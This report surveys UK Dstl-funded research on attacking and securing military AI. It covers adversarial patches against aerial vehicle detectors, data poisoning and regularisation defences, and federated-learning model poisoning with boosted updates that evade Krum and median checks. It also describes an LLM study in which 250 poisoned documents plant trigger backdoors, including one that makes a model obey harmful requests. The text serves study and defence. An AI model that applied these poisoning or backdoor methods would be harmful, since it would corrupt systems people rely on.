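# Dstl research on adversarial machine learning and the security of AI systems

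## What is Dstl, and how can military AI be attacked?

The Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) is the research laboratory of the UK Ministry of Defence (MOD). It is an executive agency, so it belongs to the ministry but has its own management, and its headquarters are at Porton Down, near Salisbury. Its scientists advise the ministry, run trials with the armed forces and do some work for policing and security. One of their newer subjects is how an enemy could deceive, corrupt or copy the AI systems that British forces are starting to use, and how to prevent it. Academics call this field adversarial machine learning, the study of attacks that exploit how a model learns or computes, and of defences against them.

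*AI and data science*, Dstl's public overview of its work in the field, lists "AI vulnerabilities" as one of nine capability areas. It gives little detail on this area beyond one trial in Australia, TORVICE (Trusted Operation of Robotic Vehicles in Contested Environments), which Dstl ran with Australian and American partners under the AUKUS pact. The trial team subjected robotic vehicles to "a range of effects" during missions such as scouting a route, to test how well their AI and autonomy held up under attack. Dstl does not say what the effects were or how the vehicles fared.

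### Who does the research

Dstl's own staff do part of the work, including trials like TORVICE. But the laboratory's stated policy is to use outside suppliers whenever it can, so when the press credits a project to Dstl, Dstl may have set the question and paid someone else to answer it.

One way to fund outside work is through the Defence and Security Accelerator (DASA), which runs competitions for innovators and is now part of UK Defence Innovation. Many of its winners are very small. DASA's list of contracts for the year to March 2023 includes £118,338.56 to a micro-business named PhoenixC4i for "EW Deception - SPARTACUS Phase 2" (EW is electronic warfare), and £66,040.26 to the University of Stirling for a project on augmented reality with machine vision.

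Dstl also contracts with universities directly. In August 2022 it awarded City, University of London £149,717, without a competition, for a year's research on the weaknesses of machine vision. Engineers normally use explainability methods to see which parts of an image led a neural network to its answer. According to Dstl's contract notice (2022), the City team was to explore whether the same information could expose the network's vulnerabilities. This is plausible, because an attacker who learned that a network recognises a vehicle mostly by its wheels would know to cover them. The notice contains no results.

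Dstl provides longer-term funding through the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), the public body that funds much of British university engineering. According to Dstl's *Partnering with the EPSRC funds vital defence research*, the two co-invest in doctoral training centres and research hubs. They also fund projects that come out of week-long workshops where academics meet government scientists. The Alan Turing Institute leads one of these projects, a two-year, £1.25 million effort to build AI that helps intelligence analysts decide what to read first.

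### The centre at the Alan Turing Institute

The Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, is Dstl's most visible academic partner. In July 2022 the two launched a joint research centre as part of the government's new Defence AI Strategy, with funding through the MOD's Chief Scientific Adviser. Dstl's *Launching the AI Research Centre for Defence* (2022) describes the centre's purpose as work on the "underpinning problems" of AI, such as learning from very little data, AI for war gaming, the limits of AI models, managing multiple sensors, human-centric AI and ethics. Dstl expected the centre to create at least five to eight academic posts. Security against attack is not listed separately, but it fits best under the limits of AI models, since an adversarial attack is a deliberate attempt to find those limits.

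In early 2022, Dstl was looking for a university to run a research hub on data for AI. Its *Serapis Tasking Form* for the work describes a plan for two hubs, with the central one at the Turing. Each was to have £800,000 in the first financial year and £1.5 million in each of the next two, or £3.8 million over three years. The form predates the July launch and uses the working title "Turing innovation hub", but it probably refers to the same centre. It assigns the Turing "underpinning" research, the same word as in the launch announcement, and the other hub opened in June 2022 under the University of Exeter.

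The centre's name is harder to follow. AIwire's *UK's MoD Launches 'Defence Centre for AI Research'* (2022), which carried the launch text on 15 July, has the abbreviation DCAR, as does ITPro's *Government launches Defence Centre for AI Research*. On Dstl's own page the centre is the AI Research Centre for Defence, or ARC-D, "initially named" the Defence Centre for AI Research, which Dstl shortens to DARC. DCAR and DARC are therefore two abbreviations of one original name, and ARC-D replaced it. The Alan Turing Institute's *Annual Report 2022-23* (2023) uses ARC-D too. (It also mentions an Applied Research Centre for Defence and Security, or ARC, which is a different body.)

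The Alan Turing Institute's *Annual Report 2023–24* (2024) describes a Defence Artificial Intelligence Research centre, DARe, which Dstl funds and which the Turing dates to January 2023. DARe may be ARC-D under a new name, its successor, or a programme that developed alongside it. The two have the same host and funder, and their dates are six months apart. But the Turing's description gives DARe its own founding date and mentions no predecessor, and neither organisation's account of its centre links the two.

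Attacks on AI are one of DARe's several explicit interests. With MITRE, a not-for-profit American research corporation, it published two "playbooks" for testing AI systems. One covers red teaming, in which a team simulates attacks on a system to find its weak points. The other covers blue teaming, in which defenders try to protect the system and limit loss of performance. DARe researchers have also worked with King's College London and University College London on protecting the AI detectors that look for Android malware. The Alan Turing Institute's *Call for proposals* invited outside experts to help DARe write a report on the vulnerabilities of machine learning models in defence. The centre was still recruiting in July 2026, and a job advertisement from the Institute listed future sensing, space systems, human-machine teaming, synthetic environments and edge AI (models that run on the device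 itself) among its fields.

### What an enemy could attack

ANVIL is a computer vision system that Dstl developed with the British Army. Drones use it to find and identify targets on search and reconnaissance missions. According to Dstl's *Developing drone technology for future warfare*, it is the first case of soldiers leading the development of such models. Operators can adapt the system within 24 hours when a new kind of target appears or conditions change. Defence Online (2026) reported in July that this speed is central to ANVIL's value in the field. The system works alongside a ground control station called FALLING INSTRUMENTS, and three Army units are receiving the combination to get used to computer vision on the battlefield. Dstl also regards it as a building block for drone swarms.

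ANVIL is a useful example because it has the parts that any such system has, and an enemy could try to attack each of them. Dstl's account mentions no attack on ANVIL and no test of it under attack.

To train a model like this, a computer feeds it labelled images and adjusts its internal numbers, called weights, until its answers match the labels. When the trained model is used, the weights normally stay fixed, and the model produces a label for each new image.

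**Adversarial examples** are inputs that an attacker has altered to make a model already in use give a wrong output, without changing the model itself. In the textbook version, *f* is the model and *x* is an image that it labels correctly. The attacker looks for a change *δ* such that *f*(*x* + *δ*) ≠ *f*(*x*), while keeping every pixel's change below a limit *ε* small enough that a person would notice nothing. A simple model shows why such a change can exist. Suppose the model just multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results. If the attacker shifts every pixel by *ε*, up or down according to the sign of its weight, the total moves by *ε* times the sum of all the weights' sizes. Each shift is invisible, but an image can have a million pixels, and all the shifts move the total in the same direction. Deep networks are more complicated, but for small changes to the input they behave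 enough like this simple model for the attack to work. An enemy facing ANVIL could not normally edit the drone's video and would have to change the scene instead, for example with an adversarial patch, which is a printed pattern placed on or near the object.

One common defence is adversarial training, in which engineers add such altered images, correctly labelled, to the training set. Imperial College London's *Adversarial machine learning* questions whether this is enough, because the space of possible attacks is very large and training examples can cover only parts of it. It favours Jacobian regularisation, which penalises the model during training for reacting sharply to small changes in its input. In early results, this did about as well as adversarial training, or better, against single perturbations that work on many images, without reducing accuracy on ordinary images.

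**Data poisoning** means tampering with the data or updates a model learns from in training, to change how it later behaves. Crude poisoning makes the model worse at everything. A subtler kind plants a backdoor, so the model behaves normally and passes its tests until a trigger chosen by the attacker appears in the image. ANVIL's main selling point, retraining within a day, helps soldiers keep up with an enemy who changes vehicles or camouflage, but it presumably also leaves them less time to check where the new images came from. An enemy who expects to be photographed also has some influence over what those images contain.

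**Model theft** means copying a model that someone else has trained. The thief can take the files, or send the model many inputs, record its outputs and train an imitation on them. Either kind of theft usually happens once the model is in use. Dstl does not specify whether ANVIL models run on the drone itself, but if one does, someone who recovers a crashed drone could copy the model's files.

**Model inversion** also targets a finished model, but the attacker is trying to recover its training data. An attacker can start with a blank or random image and keep adjusting it until the model classifies it with high confidence as, say, a particular vehicle. The result can resemble the training images. Companies usually worry about their customers' privacy, while an army's training images could reveal which enemy equipment it has photographed, and from what angle.

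The difficulty of these attacks depends on what the attacker knows. A white-box attack assumes full knowledge of the model's internals. The attacker can then calculate which direction of change in each pixel most increases the model's error, and alter the image accordingly. A black-box attack does not require knowledge of the internals. The attacker may query the model and watch how its answers change, or build a substitute model and attack that. An altered image that fools the substitute often fools the original too, since models trained on similar data tend to make similar mistakes. This is one reason to worry about theft even when the model itself is not especially secret, because a thief with a good copy can prepare white-box attacks at leisure and then use them on the real system.

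### Securing AI, and using AI for security

The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the part of the intelligence agency GCHQ that advises the UK on cyber security, says in its *Principles for the security of machine learning* that a system with machine learning in it is open to these attacks on the way it processes information as well as to traditional hacking. The attacks can damage confidentiality (theft and inversion), integrity (adversarial examples and poisoning) or availability, meaning whether the system works at all. Queen's University Belfast's *Study of research and guidance on the cyber security of AI* starts from the same three properties and adds the condition that an adversary must intend harm, so an ANVIL model that misses a tank in fog has a serious reliability problem but has not been attacked.

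Dstl has also spent heavily on using AI for security, as distinct from securing AI itself. Its Autonomous Resilient Cyber Defence (ARCD) programme, which ran for four years to March 2025, aimed to build software agents that defend military computer networks without waiting for a human. According to the *ARCD Track 1 Newsletter* from Frazer-Nash, the engineering consultancy that led the development side, the attacks on the MOD are too many and too complex for it to keep up by adding human defenders. Frazer-Nash contracted out more than 100 tasks to suppliers and funded over £20 million of research. In one task, BMT and ADSP worked with Dstl to install a team of AI agents on Dstl's replica of the system that controls a Royal Navy ship's machinery. *Towards a Generalisable Cyber Defence Agent for Real-World Computer Networks* (2025) records that in 2024 Dstl formalised a collaboration on AI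 and cyber security with DARPA, the American defence research agency, and Canada's Department of National Defence.

This programme uses AI for defence. Its £20 million does not show how much Dstl spends on protecting AI models from deception or theft, and anyone adding up the laboratory's budget for "AI and cyber" should count the two separately.

The separation is not perfect, because a defending agent that is itself a model can be attacked like any other. As part of this programme, the Turing set up a second Dstl-backed centre, AI for Cyber Defence, which is distinct from ARC-D. Frazer-Nash reports that the centre's researchers have studied how to remove backdoors from models trained by deep reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error method behind most of the defending agents, so the programme has included AI security research even though that is not its main subject. Funding can also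 be mixed within a single paper. GCHQ supported the work for *Entity-based Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (2024) through the Turing's defence programme, while Dstl funded one author, Alberto Caron.

### Why the public record is partial

Classification is the most obvious reason that little of this research is public. A list of ways to fool a British targeting system would help an enemy. Even the Dstl tasking form for the data hub has its budget range, the security level of the work and a passage in the staffing section blacked out. New DARe data scientists need security clearance, and the Turing's job advertisement adds a separate Dstl check on research workers.

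Commercial confidentiality also limits what the public can see. Under the terms Dstl chose for that hub, the university normally keeps the intellectual property, while the ministry may share the results "in confidence" within government. Publication is possible, but a project manager who wants to publish something the ministry does not own must take advice before completing the form. The public list of DASA contracts gives the supplier, title and price, but an outsider can learn little from a title like "SPARTACUS Phase 2".

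Dstl has also never released some reports that may contain nothing especially secret. The City contract is typical. Its price, dates and research question are public, but the notice doesn't include the answer. Dstl encouraged its university hubs to publish peer-reviewed papers, so outsiders can read academic work in some detail, but all they can read about a trial such as TORVICE is two sentences on a web page.

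## What has Dstl's work on deceiving image recognition shown?

Dstl and DASA have paid for several projects on fooling machine vision since 2020, but the public accounts contain no success rates. Academics have measured the effects of similar attacks on real, toy and simulated cars, and their results give some idea of how far to trust the official claims.

### How a small change fools a classifier

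The simple model described earlier adds up weighted pixels and classifies an image as a vehicle if the total is above zero. For example, it might take greyscale images of 10,000 pixels, each with a brightness between 0 (black) and 1 (white), and give every pixel a weight of either +0.01 or −0.01. If a photograph of a van scores +1.5, an attacker can change the result by darkening each pixel that has a positive weight by 0.02 and brightening each pixel that has a negative weight by the same amount. Each change lowers the score by 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.0002, so 10,000 of them lower it by 2. The score drops to −0.5, and the model no longer classifies the image as a vehicle.

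If the attacker instead shifted each pixel up or down at random by the same amount, most of the shifts would cancel out, and the score would typically move by about 0.02, a hundred times less. So the attacker has to know the weights or estimate them.

A patch changes only a small area of the picture, but changes it as much as possible. If each pixel under the patch can move by 0.5 in the harmful direction, changing 400 of them (4% of the image) also lowers the score by 2. Anyone can see the patch, but an attacker can print it.

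### Why a patch has to work on average

When a drone moves, the van falls on different pixels, which have different weights, so a pattern tuned to one view no longer matches them. Distance, shadow and the printer's inks also weaken the pattern. The attacker therefore looks for a patch *P* that minimises E[*s*(*x*, *t*(*P*))], where *x* is a photograph, *t* is a random change of size, angle and light, *s* is the model's confidence that a vehicle is there, and E is the average over the photographs and changes. Software pastes the current patch into a photograph under random conditions, runs the model, adjusts the patch to lower the score, and repeats this thousands of times.

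In *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, Du, Chen and colleagues (2021) did this with rotations of up to 20 degrees either way and random changes of scale, brightness and contrast. They also penalised colours that a printer cannot reproduce and abrupt jumps between neighbouring pixels. The penalty on abrupt jumps needs careful tuning. In *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, Woo and Lee (2026) varied it in digital tests, and their patches cut the detector's confidence by 33% with no penalty, 81% with a moderate one and 47% with a very strong one.

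An adversarial patch is much less effective when it has to work across many vehicles and viewpoints than when it is fitted to a single image. Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, measured the difference in simulated aerial images, using a segmentation model, which labels every pixel of a picture. A patch fitted to a single image made the model lose 47% of the vehicle's pixels outside the patch, while one that had to work on every vehicle and from every viewpoint made it lose only 6.5%. When they also restricted the patches to printable colours and a plausible design, these figures fell to 26% and 3%. An image in which a patch hides a whole truck is therefore a poor guide to how well a patch painted on an army's trucks would work.

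### What Dstl and DASA bought from Advai

Most public information about Dstl's own interest in these attacks concerns Advai, a small London company that tests AI systems by trying to break them. DASA began funding the company in 2020, according to DASA's April 2025 case study, *Breaking AI to Make it Better*. The first projects developed attacks and defences for computer vision and language processing, with the aim of confusing a model without a person noticing.

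Advai then worked with Dstl on printable patches. David Sully, the company's chief executive, told DASA that a drone "might read a van as a tree" or miss a vehicle. Contracts Finder (2023), the government's public register, lists a £314,434 contract, running from 24 January to 30 December 2023, that is almost certainly for this work. Dstl's *Schedule 2* for the contract gives its subject as physical adversarial patches against computer vision and lists five deliverables, all blacked out.

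Dstl had another contract with Advai at the time, which DASA's case study does not mention. Contracts Finder (2022) lists it at £296,415, from September 2022 to September 2023, and Dstl's *Schedule 2* describes it as a "One Shot" attack against computer vision. The redacted document does not explain the phrase, which may mean an attack that needs only one attempt or one example image. The two proposals' reference numbers are only three apart, so Advai probably submitted them at about the same time. The two contracts cost £610,849 in total.

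By April 2025 Advai was finishing a second phase of the patch work, this time directly with Dstl. Sully claimed that Advai could create its textures on a black-box as well as a white-box basis, and could make them resemble existing patterns. The first ability would matter in a war because an army rarely has a copy of the enemy's model, and the second because a garish patch that hides a truck from software makes the truck easier for a soldier to spot. Researchers usually make a texture resemble a reference design, such as ordinary camouflage, by adding another penalty to the optimisation that grows as the texture departs from that design.

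The last project in DASA's account, covered in one bullet point, is an Advai system that can automatically retrain AI models in the field. Such a system could help a defender quickly train a model on a newly photographed enemy patch, much as soldiers can already adapt ANVIL. DASA does not describe how Advai's system works or say whether anyone has used it.

DASA wrote the case study to show what its funding had achieved, and published it six days after Advai demonstrated its technology to the Defence Secretary and the Chancellor at Wellington Barracks. Most of the technical claims are Sully's own. DASA credits Advai with contributing to a Turing framework for AI security, but does not specify how many vehicles Advai tested, from what distance or against which models. Advai has also published an examination of five object detectors, but says the NCSC sponsored it, not Dstl (Advai, 2024).

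A former Advai researcher describes what may be the same work on a personal web page, *3D Adversarial Camouflage*. The textures covered whole vehicles and were designed to pass for military camouflage while fooling common detectors. An illustration shows a plain vehicle, one in normal camouflage that a detector still finds, and one in Advai's camouflage that the detector misses. The researcher claims that the attack achieved the highest recorded result of its kind and was tested over a wide range of camera heights and resolutions, but the page gives no numbers, and a confidentiality agreement prevents the researcher from sharing details.

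The page does not name Dstl. The work it describes is probably linked to the second phase, since the company is the same and both accounts involve textures that pass for existing patterns, but Advai could have done similar work for another customer. Outsiders cannot check the record. Other groups keep publishing new methods for the same problem, such as *R-PGA* (2026), which generates camouflage using a 3D model with adjustable lighting.

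### Dstl's work on finding weak spots

Dstl has also paid for research on defending image recognition systems. The City, University of London contract on explainability, already described, came from the Defence AI Centre's experimentation hub, which Contracts Finder (2022) records as led by Dstl. According to the tasking form on Contracts Finder, Dstl wanted the team to label the parts of an image where a network is vulnerable, and then write rules to protect the system against malicious or accidental data. It also wanted at least some of the research to use physical cameras, which suggests that it did not want results from edited image files alone.

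Dstl probably also posted another form on Contracts Finder, asking for research on attacks against image segmentation because researchers had studied attacks on ordinary classifiers far more. In simulation, Shrestha and colleagues found that patches did much more damage to some segmentation models than to any of the detectors they tested, which draw a box around each object.

### Do printed patches work from the air?

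*Adversarial AI: Coming of age or overhyped?* (Hinton, 2023), an article published by the Alan Turing Institute, opens with an intelligence analyst in an underground command centre. The analyst uses recognition software to search drone and satellite images for ammunition dumps, vehicle parks and defensive positions. Hinton examines both the research and the practicalities of deploying an attack. Most of the disagreement about adversarial AI is over these practicalities.

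Early experiments gave some support to doubts that these attacks would work in the physical world. Du and colleagues report that Kurakin and colleagues printed altered images, photographed them with a phone and found that the attack became weaker. Lu and colleagues then found the same loss at different angles and distances. In 2020 den Hollander and colleagues designed patches to hide vehicles from an aerial detector, but only pasted them into pictures. Hartnett and colleagues printed theirs. According to Shrestha and colleagues, Hartnett's team found the attack substantially harder from overhead than in earlier settings, and concluded that the real threat may be lower than other researchers had suggested.

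The best open evidence on the other side comes from the 2021 experiment, in which Du and colleagues put printed patches on or around three real cars in Australia. One design was a sheet of paper about 1.2 by 0.8 metres on the roof, and the other was three long strips on the ground around the car. They filmed the cars from a tenth-floor balcony, about 40 metres up, and from a drone at 60 metres. The detector was YOLOv3, a widely used model that they had retrained on overhead pictures of cars.

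From the balcony, the roof sheet cut the detector's average confidence to between 20% and 34% of its level without a patch. From the drone, it cut confidence to 21%, 51% and 75% for the three cars. The ground strips had done better than the roof sheet in computer tests, but outdoors they only cut confidence to 43% for one car and 75% for another. Lower confidence does not always hide a car, because one that scores 0.9 without a patch still scores about 0.67 if it keeps 75% of that. This is above the 0.5 cut-off the team used to count detections when preparing its images.

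The attackers also had the unusual advantages of knowing the detector completely and having trained the patches on hundreds of photographs of the same street and car park. An army could photograph its own vehicles from above, but it would not normally have the enemy's model.

Woo and Lee's June 2026 paper repeats the physical results of Du and colleagues, whom it credits in the heading of its results table. The confidence ratios and the numbers of video frames are identical, so the two papers report only one experiment on full-size cars. Shrestha and colleagues later mistakenly counted Woo and Lee's paper as independent physical evidence.

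Only the digital results are new. On clean images, the detector scored 56% for average precision, a standard measure that penalises both missed objects and false alarms. An optimised roof patch lowered the score to 6%, but a random pattern of the same size lowered it to 20%, so about 36 of the 50 points lost did not require adversarial design. The difference was clearer in the detector's confidence, which fell by 73% with the optimised patch and 29% with the random one. Du and colleagues tested random patterns digitally but not on the real cars, so some of the drop they saw outdoors may have come simply from covering the roof.

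Shrestha and colleagues compared every result with that of an unoptimised decal of the same size. They limited the optimised decal to colours they had measured from their own printer. It made four detectors miss between 3% and 5% of the simulated vehicles they had previously found, but the unoptimised decal made them miss 1% to 5%. The adversarial pattern added less than two percentage points for each detector. On segmentation models, it added from about 2 to 60 points.

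Distance mattered even more. With the camera almost directly above, the decal fooled one segmentation model 69% of the time at 19 to 30 metres, 18% at 30 to 40, 7% at 40 to 50 and 4% at 50 to 63. As the camera rises, each pixel covers more ground, and any detail smaller than a pixel averages out. The heights at which this happens depend on the camera, so these findings do not contradict the 2021 result from 60 metres. But they suggest that satellites would be harder to fool. If one pixel covers 30 centimetres, the roof sheet from the Australian experiment fills about four pixels by three, which leaves hardly any room for a pattern.

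For a physical test, Shrestha and colleagues stuck printed decals on two die-cast model vehicles and photographed them from close enough that each looked as large as a real vehicle would from the air. In all 21 pairs of photographs within the simulated range of heights, the detector still found the vehicle with the decal on. A decal hid a vehicle from the detector only once, at a simulated height below that range.

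All 21 attempts in the physical test failed, but the sample is too small to show that printing ruined the attack. The highest success rate *p* consistent with this result at 95% confidence satisfies (1 − *p*)²¹ = 0.05, which gives 13.3%. The rate in the simulation was lower, at 12.1%. If that were the true rate, 21 independent attempts would all fail about 7% of the time. The team makes no claim about full-size vehicles outdoors.

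### What this means for Advai's claims

Sully's claim that a drone might fail to detect a vehicle is believable if the patch is large, the drone is flying low, and the attacker knows the model. Du and colleagues came close to achieving this with patches printed on paper.

The claims about the second phase are harder to believe without numbers. The effect of an attack on an unknown model is hard to predict. A decal that Shrestha and colleagues optimised on two models worked very well on a third and hardly at all on others. Making a patch inconspicuous also makes it less effective. In one of their comparisons, requiring smooth areas, printable colours and a plausible design reduced the success rate of a 1.2-metre patch from 4.2% to 0.1%. A smoother pattern might escape the many defences that detect patches by their sharp detail, but the team did not test this.

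None of these results disproves Advai's claim. The camouflage on the researcher's page covers the whole vehicle, so it has far more area than a decal on one flat panel and can be seen from more angles. Advai may also have tested against weaker models or found better methods. To settle the question, Dstl would have to publish the number of vehicles, the distances, the models and, above all, the result for ordinary camouflage under the same conditions.

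### Fooling several sensors at once

Dstl's other public effort on deception is much broader than adversarial machine learning. DASA's *Autonomous sensor management and sensor counter deception* (2023) invited proposals for Dstl-funded research on how a network of sensors should behave when an enemy is trying to mislead it. It starts from problems such as a pattern that hides a truck from a camera but has no effect on radar. Its examples of deception include hiding, decoys, changing a vehicle's signature, radar jamming and dazzling optical sensors. Adversarial patches would also fit the description.

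The first phase offered £800,000 for 6 to 12 projects and set two challenges. One was to decide automatically where sensors should point or move next. The other was to detect deception, measure its effect and reduce it. Suppliers had to reach technology readiness level 3 out of 9, which means a proof of concept. They also had to write code compatible with Stone Soup, an open-source framework for testing tracking algorithms, and deliver it under a licence that lets Dstl publish it.

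The second phase, which opened on 2 December 2025, combines the challenges. According to UKDI-DASA's *£1m competition launched to advance autonomous sensor technologies*, it offers £1 million from the MOD Chief Scientific Adviser's budget and is expected to fund two collaborative projects. UKDI-DASA's *Autonomous Sensor Management and Sensor Counter Deception Phase 2* (2025) says the projects must start at level 4 and reach level 6, a demonstration in a relevant environment with a representative network of sensors, by 31 December 2027. Dstl would like suppliers to demonstrate their systems at a NATO event that year. The MOD also plans to deliver its Digital Targeting Web, which will connect sensors to decision-makers and weapons, in 2027.

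Combining sensors can help, as a simple example shows. Suppose there is an even chance that a vehicle is in a field. A camera normally misses 10% of vehicles and never reports one that is not there. If it reports nothing, the odds are 10 to 1 against a vehicle being in the field. If a radar then picks up a return that is 20 times as likely with a vehicle present as without one, the combined odds become 2 to 1 in favour.

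Suppose the software also allows for a 30% chance that any vehicle in the field has a patch that always fools the camera. The camera would then miss a vehicle 37% of the time (0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3), so detecting nothing is weaker evidence that no vehicle is there, and the odds that one is there rise to 7.4 to 1. The software could also send a drone to look from another side, where a roof patch is out of view. UKDI-DASA asks for methods like this, which account for possible deception from the start.

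The calculation assumes that whatever fools the camera does not also fool the radar. That is reasonable for a sheet of printed paper, but a full-size decoy with a metal body could fool both. An enemy who knew that the software treated its camera as less reliable could concentrate on fooling the radar instead.

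## What has Dstl supported on data poisoning and model theft?

Less is public about Dstl's interest in data poisoning and model theft than about its work on deceiving image recognition, and Dstl's partners produced most of the open research. The main exceptions are two papers on data poisoning that a Dstl scientist wrote with Imperial College London. The papers give full results, unlike the accounts of Advai's patches, and the team released its code.

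### Dstl's own research on poisoning

*Regularization Can Help Mitigate Poisoning Attacks... with the Right Hyperparameters* (Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues, 2021) studied how much damage an attacker can do by adding false examples to a model's training data. Dstl funded the research, and one of the four authors, Phillippa Spencer, worked in its Cyber and Information Systems Division.

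The defence they examined is regularisation, which penalises large weights. Suppose a model predicts *y* as *w* times *x* and is trained on 20 points at *x* = 1, *y* = 1. The best fit is *w* = 1. An attacker adds one false point at *x* = 3, *y* = −3. Least-squares fitting now gives *w* = Σ*xy* / Σ*x*² = (20 − 9) / (20 + 9) = 0.38, so one point in 21 has cut the slope by more than half. A penalty of *λw*² changes the formula to *w* = Σ*xy* / (Σ*x*² + *λ*). With *λ* = 20, the false point lowers *w* from 0.50 to 0.22, a drop of 0.28 instead of 0.62. However, the penalty also makes the slope wrong when there is no attack, because *w* is 0.50 instead of 1.

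The result therefore depends on how the defender chooses *λ*. Earlier researchers had fixed it in advance and concluded that regularisation gave little protection. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues let the defender adjust it in response to the attack, using a small set of examples *V* that the defender knows to be genuine. If *D* is the original training data, *P* the false examples and *L* the model's loss (a measure of its error), the contest is

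min over *λ*, max over *P*, of *L*(*V*, *w*\*), where *w*\* minimises *L*(*D* ∪ *P*, *λ*, *w*).

The attacker chooses *P* to maximise the error on *V*, the defender chooses *λ* to minimise it, and training then produces the weights *w*\*.

The team tested this on simple classifiers that distinguished handwritten zeros from eights, T-shirts from pullovers, and dogs from fish. The attacker knew the data, the model and *λ*. When *λ* was very small, or tuned only on clean data, the error rose sharply as the share of false examples grew. A very large *λ* kept the error stable but high, even without an attack. The adjusted *λ* did as well as the clean-tuned one without an attack, and about as well as the very large one under heavy poisoning.

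*Hyperparameter Learning under Data Poisoning* (Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues, 2023), which Spencer also co-authored, extended the method to neural networks. Poisoning affected the later layers of a network more strongly, and a separate penalty for each layer could help.

Both papers use small benchmark datasets, and the search for false examples can miss the most damaging ones, so a stronger attack may exist. They also test only attacks that raise the overall error. A backdoor leaves the error on ordinary examples almost unchanged, so tuning *λ* on a trusted set would probably not reveal it. A unit that retrains ANVIL within a day could use a few hundred vetted images to limit attacks that raise the overall error, but it would need another defence against backdoors.

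Dstl has also paid for research on that problem through its ARCD programme on automated cyber defence. *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space* (2024) describes a classifier that looks for triggers in a network's activations, the values its internal units take as it processes an input. The idea is that a trigger can look harmless in the input but still produce an unusual pattern inside the network.

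### Poisoning a model that allies train together

Allies may want to train one model on all their data without showing each other the data. In federated learning, each participant trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends only the changes in the weights, called an update, to a central server. The server averages the updates, applies the average to the shared model and starts another round.

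With ten equal participants, the new weights are *w* + (*δ*₁ + … + *δ*₁₀)/10, where *w* is the current weights and each *δ* is one participant's update. An honest update is therefore added at a tenth of its size. If one participant multiplies its update by ten, the division by ten cancels out and the original update is added in full.

In *Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens*, Bhagoji, Chakraborty and colleagues (2018) tried this with ten participants, one of them malicious, and a model that sorts small pictures of clothing into ten types. The attacker wanted the model to classify one particular sandal as a sneaker. Within about four rounds, the shared model did so with 99% confidence and still classified other pictures well. Without the multiplication, the attack failed. The malicious participant trained on 1,000 mislabelled copies of the sandal, but averaging diluted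 their effect to nothing.

A server that checks updates could detect the simplest version of the attack, because the malicious update performs badly on ordinary pictures. So the team added penalties that kept the update accurate and close to the average of the previous round's honest updates. This version passed an accuracy check in 10 of 15 rounds, and a further refinement escaped detection in almost all of them. Two methods of combining updates designed to withstand malicious participants also failed in most rounds. Krum, which selects the update closest to its neighbours, selected the attacker's in 26 of 40 rounds. When the server took the median of each weight instead, the attack still succeeded in 11 of 14 rounds.

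The attacker was one of only ten participants, which is a large share, and only had to get a single image of a sandal misclassified. When the team used 100 participants and drew ten at random for each round, the attack still worked overall, but its effect disappeared in some rounds that left the attacker out.

The UK Ministry of Defence helped pay for this research. The acknowledgements in the 2019 conference version of *Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens* credit the ministry and the US Army Research Laboratory under agreement W911NF-16-3-0001, along with several American funders. The same agreement number is on the cover of the *Final Report* (2021) of the Distributed Analytics and Information Sciences International Technology Alliance (DAIS ITA), a US-UK research programme that ran from 2016 to 2021. According to the University of Southampton's *DAIS ITA* page, it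 was a $100 million programme funded by Dstl and the US Army Research Laboratory.

Dstl helped fund the programme, and its researchers worked in the alliance alongside a consortium led by IBM, but there is no sign that they worked on this attack. Researchers at Princeton and IBM wrote the paper, and DAIS ITA's *Model Poisoning Attacks and Defences in Federated Learning* credits the project to IBM, Princeton and the Army Research Laboratory. The alliance lists Dstl as a contributor to other projects, such as one on sharing information over poor connections, so its omission here is probably accurate.

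The alliance later developed a defence that keeps only the largest entries of an update and caps their total size. If the cap is about the size of an honest update, an attacker gains nothing by multiplying an update by ten. DAIS ITA said the work was at the proof-of-concept stage. *Model poisoning attacks against distributed machine learning systems* (Tomsett, Chan and Chakraborty, 2019) also studied networks with no central server, where no single party can inspect every update.

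Defending federated learning against malicious updates remains an open problem. In *Federated Learning Security*, Martinez del Rincon and Alouani describe their current project on it at Queen's University Belfast for the Laboratory for AI Security Research (LASR), a UK public-private partnership. They don't mention Dstl. They point out that many defences assume a malicious update looks different from an honest one, but a competent attacker can make the two look alike. Privacy protections can make detection harder, because a server that cannot see individual updates cannot pick out a malicious one. The project will compare attacks and defences on networks of many small devices.

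### How many documents it takes to poison a language model

Language models learn from text that comes largely from the public web, where attackers can also publish. Researchers used to assume that to poison a model, an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of its training text, which would make large models harder to poison because they train on more text.

Souly, Rando and colleagues tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025). The team came mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, mixing 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens (words or pieces of words).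 The attack succeeded if the finished model wrote gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise.

A hundred documents were not enough, but 250 worked at every model size. For the largest model, those 250 documents made up about 420,000 of the 260 billion training tokens, or 0.00016%. An earlier study had assumed that the attacker controlled 0.1% of the data, which for that model would be about 155,000 documents of the same length.

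The team found the same pattern in fine-tuning, the shorter training that adapts a finished model. They taught Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, to obey harmful requests only when a trigger was present. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed the number of poisoned examples they needed.

This is strong evidence about how easily an attacker can plant a simple backdoor during training. It is weaker evidence about the models people use, because developers give those further safety training, and the team did not test whether the backdoors survive it. In another experiment, a model learned to switch from English to German after a trigger, and continued training on clean text slowly weakened this behaviour. More complicated behaviour, such as sabotaging a task in one specific situation, might also take more documents to teach.

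Dstl had no identifiable part in the study. No author lists Dstl as an affiliation, and the acknowledgements include "His Majesty's Government" but no specific department.

### Copying a model by asking it questions

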